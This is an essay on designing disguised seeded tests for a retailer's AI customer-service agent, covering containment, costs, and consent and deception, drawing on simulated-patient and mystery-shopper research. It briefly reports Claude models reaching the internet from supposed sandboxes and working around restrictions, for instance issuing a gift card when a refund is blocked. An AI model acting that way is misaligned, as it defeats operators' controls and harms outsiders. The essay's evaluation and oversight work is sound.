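A tester can't contain a disguised test by instructing the agent, because a line such as "send no email during this conversation" would reveal the test. Containment also has to work whatever the agent believes about its environment, because what it has been told may be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outsiders' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

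The test account should have an email address on a domain the tester owns and a phone number the tester answers. Delivery addresses are harder to choose, because an invented address may be somebody's home and a reused one can reveal which tasks are seeded. The retailer could ask a few dozen employees to let it use their home addresses and return any goods that arrive.

The warehouse, the accounts department and the people who prepare training data need to know which orders are seeds, but the agent must not know. Houston's case-management software has hidden which cases are seeded from everyone outside the Quality Division since 2017. The retailer's other systems can check the tester's register of seeds, but what they do with that information can still reveal the seeds to the agent. For example, if the warehouse system cancels every seeded order within a minute, an agent that looks up the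 order will see the cancellation.

The tester can also intercept outgoing actions. When the agent refunds a seeded order, a program holds back the payment and returns the confirmation that the payment company would have sent. But each interception removes part of the path being tested. Suppose that 2% of real card refunds bounce, and the agent ignores the error message half the time. An intercepted test misses these failures, which affect 1% of refunds, so a true failure rate of 4% would be measured as 3%. The agent can also recognize the test from the false confirmation, for instance if it arrives in 0.02 seconds when a real one takes two seconds.

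| Where the tester stops the refund | What the test no longer covers | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At the agent's refund tool | The retailer's refund software, the payment company and the bank | Nothing through the refund itself |
| Where the payment leaves the retailer's systems | The payment company and the bank | False entries in the accounts and stock records |
| Nowhere, and the tester's card receives the money | Nothing | False entries, fees, or a payment to a stranger's card |

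For a $38 refund, the option in the last row is often the best choice, as long as another control blocks payments to any other card. A similar compromise for goods is to let the order pass through the whole warehouse and have an employee take the parcel off the pile before the courier comes. This tests nearly everything, but it takes the employee a few minutes per parcel.

The tester can limit the harm from a mistake by capping the agent's actions for each seed, perhaps at $100 in refunds and two emails. If the agent tries to refund $3,800 for the kettle, the cap blocks the refund, but the tester should still record a failure because the test is meant to catch such mistakes.

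Ending the task at that point is safer than returning an error message, which the agent might try to work around. Anthropic called most of the behaviour in its October report "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task as given. Similarly, an agent that can't issue a refund might send a gift card instead. But ending the task prevents the tester from learning whether the agent would have noticed and corrected its mistake, so it helps to report these cases separately.

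Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic stop of this kind. When a classifier detects that a model is trying to break out of a test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A retailer also needs a switch that stops all the seeded tasks at once while the agent keeps serving real customers. Whoever uses the switch should get a list of the parcels and payments still under way.

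A seed's effects have to be reversed record by record, because restoring last night's backup would also erase the day's real orders. A script should compare the records before and after each seed and report every difference, including any missing from the answer key. In the kettle example, the script would have revealed the shipment and the agent's note that same evening.

Finally, the tester should log every seed's account, the time it was sent, the changes it caused and who confirmed the clean-up, because searching for test activity afterwards is far more work. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for security incidents and found three, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and a first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. With a complete log, the retailer would have 500 seeds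 a week to check.

### The price of 500 seeds a week

Houston's published costs are a useful starting point, although they are for physical evidence. In 2018 the laboratory spent about $30,000 on supplies for its mock cases, nearly all of it on blood samples, and about $28,000 on ordinary declared tests from outside suppliers. The other mock cases were cheap because the police donated drugs and guns that were due for destruction, which also looked more authentic than bought materials. Old requests from a retailer's log are also cheap and look more authentic than invented ones.

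Labour was probably the larger expense, but Hundl and colleagues give no figure for it. Five people shared the work alongside their other duties, and one of them did most of it. The researchers concluded that a programme needs at least two full-time staff. Two people working 40 hours a week would have nearly five hours for each of Houston's 71 monthly cases. This estimate excludes the time analysts spent on mock cases instead of real ones.

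The budget below covers the retailer's 500 seeds. All of its figures are assumptions, including hourly wages of $50 for testers and engineers and $30 for customer-service employees.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per week |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking answer keys | 6 minutes per seed | $2,500 |
| Fictitious identities | $0.50 per seed, plus 2 hours of upkeep | $350 |
| Computing | $0.30 per seed for the agent and the simulated customer | $150 |
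| Employees' time | 50 handovers of 12 minutes each | $300 |
| Clean-up | 25 seeds that the script can't reverse, at 24 minutes each | $500 |
| Reading trajectories | 20 failures and 40 passes, at 10 minutes each | $500 |
| Replacing worn-out templates | 8 hours | $400 |
| Maintaining the containment | 10 hours | $500 |
| Building the system | 520 hours, spread over a year | $500 |
| Total | | $5,700 |

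Each seed costs $11.40, of which only 30 cents is for computing. Testers and engineers spend about 11 minutes on each seed, not counting the time to build the system. That is plausibly much less time than a Houston case takes, because nobody has to prepare a drug sample or drive to a property room. But six minutes for an answer key may be too low an estimate, especially for disputed charges. If each key took half an hour, the total cost would rise to $15,700.

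The alternative is to have people grade real tasks. If a reviewer on the same wage needs 15 minutes to work out what should have happened, each task costs $12.50 and 500 cost $6,250. The two methods cost the same when grading takes just under 14 minutes per task. A plain refund might take only five minutes to grade. Grading 500 of them would then cost about $2,100, and seeding would be poor value even before allowing for any bias in the seeds. Grading also allows a reviewer who finds a wrong refund to a real customer to correct it, which seeding does not.

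Seeding becomes much cheaper when the operator can use the same cases twice. Suppose the retailer wants to compare the old agent with a new version it is trying out on some of its customers. Sending the same 500 cases to the new version costs $1,700, or $3.40 per seed, for fresh identities, computing, employees' time, clean-up and reading. Grading another 500 real tasks would cost another $6,250. The saving shrinks if the agent starts to recognise the cases, or if the operator has to rewrite them to prevent that.

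The budget leaves out accidents. If one seed in 10,000 escaped containment and caused $20,000 of damage, the retailer could expect two or three such accidents a year. They would add an average of $1,000 a week, bringing the total to $6,700, slightly more than the cost of grading 500 real tasks.

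## Consent and deception

The budget above includes ten hours a week that employees spend on seeded handovers. Nobody has told them that the customers they are helping don't exist. A seeded task can deceive or burden several groups of people, and the tester can't ask all of them for consent first.

### Whose consent is at stake

| Who | What a seeded task can do to them | Who could agree to it |
|---|---|---|
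| The operator, if an outsider sends the task | Use up computing and staff time, and leave false entries in its records | A manager with authority over the agent, in writing |
| Employees who review or complete the agent's work | Waste their effort, and perhaps count against them | Each employee, or a union on behalf of all |
| Customers who share the agent's queue or memory | Make them wait, or give them a worse answer because of a note the agent made during a test | In practice, nobody |
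| Outsiders whom the agent contacts | Lead them to act on a false report | Only the person or company contacted |
| The supplier of the model | Send it traffic that looks like fraud or abuse | The supplier, in its terms or by special permission |

Customers rarely read the shop's terms of use, so a line there about testing would hardly count as consent. Outsiders haven't seen the terms, and the Philadelphia police had no chance to decline a false tip. The operator therefore has to use containment to keep the tests from affecting customers and outsiders.

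Employees are the hardest case because the operator can ask for their consent but may not want to. Collins, Moles and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical considerations for mystery shopper studies of pharmaceutical sales*, list four options for covert tests of pharmacies. Researchers can seek consent from each person, the employer, or a professional body, or they can ask an ethics board to waive it. Each successive option makes the study easier to run but gives the people in it less say.

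### Simulated patients

Medical researchers have long used this kind of deception. A simulated patient is a mystery shopper who visits or telephones a doctor, nurse or pharmacist and pretends to have a particular illness.

Derkx, Rethans and colleagues (2008), in *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling at Dutch out of hours centres*, tested the centres that Dutch patients call in the evening. Trained callers presented each of seven cases three times to each of 17 centres, for a total of 357 calls. Six of the cases were paired, and the two cases in each pair differed in one answer. In one pair, the caller's five-year-old had vomited, and in one version he had also fallen and hit his head that afternoon. The caller mentioned the fall only if asked.

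The call handlers asked 21% of the questions that a panel of doctors considered essential. They nearly always gave the right advice when the patient could safely stay at home, but invited the patient in on only 17 of the 153 calls where a doctor should have seen the patient that evening. A test made up of the harmless versions would have given the centres an excellent score. (A retailer can use the same design, with pairs of refund requests that differ only in a fact the agent has to ask for.)

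None of the 17 centres reported noticing a test call. Other studies have found low recognition rates too. *Strategies for Optimal Implementation of Simulated Clients for Measuring Quality of Care* (Fitzpatrick and Tumlinson, 2017) describes a study of nearly 500 drug sellers in Uganda, who said they had suspected the fake customer 3% of the time. In Kenya, staff questioned whether the patient was real in one of 134 visits.

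Song, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, sent simulated patients to 594 doctors on Chinese medical platforms. The consultations were written, so they resemble a retailer's chat window more closely than a clinic visit does. The researchers put the recognition rate at zero because no doctor voiced a suspicion, but a doctor who suspects a patient may well not say so.

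*Using Unannounced Standardized Patients to Assess the Quality of Tuberculosis Care* (Zhao, Gillani and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in Pakistan. The researchers told 44 doctors to expect a fake patient within two months and asked them to write down the name of anyone they suspected. The doctors identified 3.6% of the fake patients. They identified none of those with a simple cough and fever, but 10.5% of those with a more unusual story, a history of unfinished tuberculosis treatment.

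These studies differ widely in what the staff knew. In Nepal, each health worker consented by telephone and knew to expect three visits, according to *Evaluation of Academic Detailing Programme on Childhood Diarrhoea Management*. Derkx and colleagues asked all 105 Dutch centres for permission, got it from 98, and chose 17 without telling them. In Kenya, the clinic managers consented.

*Medication Recommendation, Counseling, and Pricing for Nasal Sprays in German Community Pharmacies* notified pharmacies by letter that visits would take place some time in 2020 and gave them no way to opt out. The paper describes the letter as a way to ensure informed consent, but the pharmacies were only notified, since they could not refuse. Another German study, *The Quality of Counselling for Oral Emergency Contraceptive Pills*, told the pharmacies only afterwards. The Ugandan drug sellers were never told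 about the test, and an ethics board approved this.

### The argument for not asking each person

In 2011 the US Department of Health and Human Services planned to use simulated patients to find out how easily people could get a doctor's appointment. The department shelved the study after critics called it government spying on doctors and objected to deceiving people without their consent. Rhodes and Miller (2012) used the episode to work out when such a study is justified. Consent protects people's freedom to choose and shields them from unreasonable risks. But valid results matter ethically too, because only the value of the knowledge can justify the risks people bear. Rhodes and Miller concluded that researchers may do without consent if the study is minimally intrusive, the risks and burdens are minimal, the data stay confidential and society stands to learn something useful. The need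 for consent grows as researchers interact more with the people they study.

The argument for a seeded refund would rest on four claims, all of which critics can dispute: the operator needs to know the failure rate, warning people of each test would spoil the result, the test does very little harm, and a general announcement or a later explanation treats people with enough respect.

The case for deception depends partly on the value of the information it yields. Access to medical care is a public concern, whereas the accuracy of kettle refunds matters mostly to one shop and its customers. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005) explains that the American Psychological Association allows deception only if the study has significant value and no effective method without deception is feasible. A retailer that can cheaply have people grade plain refunds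 has an effective method without deception for those cases, but it has a better case for seeding rare disputes.

Who wants the information also matters. Blinkhorn (2013), in *Secret Shoppers and Conflicts of Interest*, discusses a fictional insurer that announces its employees will pose as patients at the clinics it pays. Blinkhorn accepts the deception but rejects the plan, because the clinics had no choice and the insurer might use the results to drop some of them. She suggests that an independent firm make the visits, that the clinic help decide what to measure, and that the insurer not see the results. The last condition wouldn't suit an auditor whose job is to inform the public, but that auditor can still agree beforehand on what it will publish and show the operator the answer keys after the test.

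**Whether notice spoils the test.** Two ethics boards waived consent for the study in *Variations in the quality of tuberculosis care in urban India*, partly because the doctors met at association meetings and so were more likely to recognise the patients. The boards for Zhao and colleagues' main study in Pakistan feared that, if asked for consent, careless doctors would refuse and the others would behave better than usual.

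The Dutch study suggests that general notice does less damage than this. Only seven centres withheld permission, and call handlers did badly even though their employers had agreed to a possible test. The calls were spread over twelve months, and few people can stay unusually careful for that long. However, the study had no comparison group without notice, and the centres may not have told every call handler. Similarly, in an experiment that Miller and colleagues describe, students who expected electric shocks that never came were equally anxious whether or not the researchers had told them that psychologists sometimes deceive their subjects. But that warning was vague, and students may expect to be misled even without one. According to *Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews*, the recommended approach is to ask health workers to agree in principle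 without telling them the date.

Testing an AI agent requires less secrecy towards people than testing doctors, because the agent must not know about the test but employees usually can. The agent's part ends when it hands a fictitious customer to an employee, so a program can immediately notify the employee that the customer is a seed. This doesn't change the measured failure rate, and it saves the retailer most of the ten hours. The employee must not write "test" in a record that the agent will later read. The operator needs to keep employees unaware only if it is also testing them, for example to measure the reviewers' capture rate.

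**Whether the harm is small.** The American College of Emergency Physicians opposes fictitious patients in emergency departments. Its *Fictitious Patients* (2008) calls deception unethical and warns of delays for other patients, unnecessary drugs and improper bills. At the American Medical Association's annual meeting that year, more than a dozen doctors also complained about delays, although the association's ethics council had asked members to endorse the use of fictitious patients (KFF Health News, *American Medical Association Members Say 'Secret Shoppers' Should Not Be Used*).

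The worry about delays has some basis. In Zhao and colleagues' main study, at least one other patient was waiting during 91% of the 3,321 visits. Blinkhorn replies that a few fake patients make no significant difference to a busy practice. Michelle Meyer, a legal scholar quoted in *“Mystery patient” research*, would limit such studies to non-emergency care. *Secret shopper studies* recommends never booking an appointment and keeping telephone scripts short.

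Seeded tasks make the retailer's customers wait longer, especially when its staff are busy. If the agent hands over a tenth of all its tasks, 50 seeded handovers add 1% to the 5,000 real ones. In a simple textbook queue model with one employee and random arrivals, 1% more work makes the average wait 2% longer if the employee is busy half the time, but 11% longer if the employee is busy 90% of the time. Telling employees immediately that a customer is fictitious would remove nearly all of this delay.

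Tests can also harm the people whose mistakes they expose. The Kenyan board required the researchers to keep individual health workers' identities confidential, and the researchers reported only the combined results of all 19 clinics. But Collins and colleagues ask whether keeping quiet about an unsafe practitioner puts the public at risk, and advise researchers to explain beforehand what they will disclose. A seeded refund might reveal an employee sending money to a friend's card, so the retailer should tell employees in advance that it will act on fraud but not on ordinary mistakes.

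Miller and colleagues argue that explaining a deception afterwards may soften its effects but doesn't undo the wrong, just as compensation for an injury doesn't cancel the violation of a person's rights. An explanation can also cause distress. In the Uganda study, many of the drug sellers operated informally and perhaps illegally. The researchers thought that telling them could cause more fear and anger than saying nothing, because the sellers probably wouldn't believe that the data were only for research. That may be right, but the argument is uncomfortable because it makes the people with the most to fear from a test the least likely to be told about it.

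Blinkhorn's better argument for the deception is that an accurate assessment requires hiding the shopper's identity. She also argues that patients lie to their doctors anyway, but this seems a poor excuse, since it would equally let a retailer deceive its employees because some customers lie to get refunds. Meyer adds that health professionals are paid to serve patients, so testing whether they do is less of an imposition on them than an experiment is on a patient. The same is true of the retailer's employees, but not of the manufacturer who investigates a faulty kettle that never existed.

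Miller and colleagues propose "authorised deception", in which researchers tell people, before they decide whether to take part, that some of what they hear will be misleading, that an independent committee has reviewed the study, and that they will get an explanation at the end. A retailer could tell its staff that about one customer in a hundred is fictitious, say what it will do with the results, and let anyone who objects work on other tasks. This wouldn't prevent all resentment. Alinier and Oriot (2022), in *Simulation-based education*, warn that clinicians may feel betrayed by an unannounced simulated patient even if they consented months earlier. An occasional reminder would probably help.

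Academic researchers can ask an ethics board to judge these claims. Radford University summarises the long-standing US conditions for waiving informed consent: the study involves minimal risk, the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and people receive further information afterwards where appropriate. A company checking its own service usually has no such board, but it can have somebody outside the test team apply the same conditions.

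### Deceiving the agent

A seeded task also misleads the agent. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic writes that it cares about being honest with the model but has to weigh this against the need to test it in artificial scenarios. An agent that has learned to expect fake customers may also distrust real ones and refuse them valid refunds, which is another reason to keep seeds out of the training data. The operator can avoid lying in its own name by truthfully telling the agent that some customers may be fictitious and that all of them should get the same service. This notice might prompt the agent to look for clues about which customers are fictitious, so the operator should first compare the failure rate with and without it.

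### The flawed Linux patches

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota sent flawed patches under false names to the maintainers of Linux. Each patch fixed a small problem but created the conditions for a serious security hole. The researchers seeded these faults to see whether reviewers would notice them, which made the maintainers the subjects of the experiment. The researchers say that whenever a maintainer approved a patch by email, they immediately pointed out the flaw, supplied a correct version and asked the maintainer not to use the first one.

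Wu and Lu didn't consider this research on people, so they didn't consult the university's ethics board first. After others objected, the board reviewed the study and agreed that it wasn't human research. In April 2021, a student from the same group submitted poor patches unrelated to the experiment. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, mistook them for another test, banned contributions from the university and began removing its earlier ones.

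Developers then rechecked 435 contributions from the university and found 349 correct and 39 in need of repair. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board concluded that reviewers had caught or ignored all the invalid patches in the experiment. But the experiment left maintainers unsure which of the university's patches they could trust, and finding out took far more work than reading a few bad patches. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

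The researchers said they hadn't asked permission because the maintainers would then have been looking for flawed patches. The Dutch study shows a way to avoid this problem. The researchers could have asked the project's leaders to agree to a few flawed patches at some point in the following year, and given one leader a list of the false names and the power to block the patches. Because that person could have checked the list, the student's patches would not have looked like another secret experiment. Individual reviewers might still have been angry, particularly since many Linux contributors are volunteers. The project's guidelines for researchers now require the explicit agreement of the developers involved, which is stricter than the Dutch approach.

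### The emails about privacy law

In late 2021, researchers at Princeton and Radboud universities studied how websites handle requests for personal data under European and Californian privacy law. They emailed website owners under invented identities and asked about their procedures. Some messages cited the Californian statute and asked for a reply within 45 days. Many recipients ran small sites to which the law didn't apply. Some thought they were about to be sued, and some paid for legal advice. Jonathan Mayer, who led the study, apologised that December. The researchers stopped sending emails, explained the study to the recipients and promised to delete the data.

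Princeton's ethics board had also decided that the study was not research on human subjects, because the questions were about companies' procedures. Both boards' definitions of human research left out people who had to deal with the consequences. The Linux maintainers knew how to assess a bad patch, but many of the website owners couldn't tell whether the email was a threat. Warning every website would have been difficult, but the researchers could have left out the statute and the deadline, or included a way to check that the email was harmless.

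The burden of a test message depends on what a reasonable recipient would do in response, not on how long it takes to read. If a retailer's tester invents a customer who threatens to sue over a disputed charge, the agent may rightly pass the case to the legal department. The tester should warn that department or leave the threat out.

### Codes, laws and terms of service

The mystery shopping guidelines of Britain's Market Research Society require employers to tell staff that mystery shoppers may check their service from time to time, why, and whether the reports will identify individuals. An employer may use the results in decisions about someone's job only if the employment contract allows it. When a company sends shoppers to a competitor, whose staff have had no notice, the shoppers should not identify the staff or take up an unreasonable amount of their time. The two German pharmacy studies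 followed a similar German guideline, under which the researchers recorded their data so that nobody could identify the staff.

These codes bind members of a profession and concern the people a shopper meets. They apply well to the retailer's employees but give little guidance on what an agent might do to a third party.

Public authorities can rely on the law instead of consent, as the Synar inspectors do. Regulation (EU) 2017/2394, which has applied since January 2020, requires member states to let their consumer authorities make test purchases, under a cover identity where necessary, to detect breaches of the consumer laws it covers. An authority could use this power to order a kettle from the retailer, cancel within the 14 days that EU law allows for most online purchases, and check whether the agent grants the refund. The correct answer would be known in advance because the law requires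 the refund. The regulation gives no such power to journalists, academics or private auditors.

Private testers depend on permission. Creating false accounts often breaches a website's terms, and the supplier of the underlying model may block traffic that looks like an attack. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, published a standard version of this promise for companies to adopt. It covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Testers of the retailer's agent therefore need the retailer's permission even if the model supplier has made such a promise, and that permission doesn't bind the supplier or the payment company that handles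 the refund.
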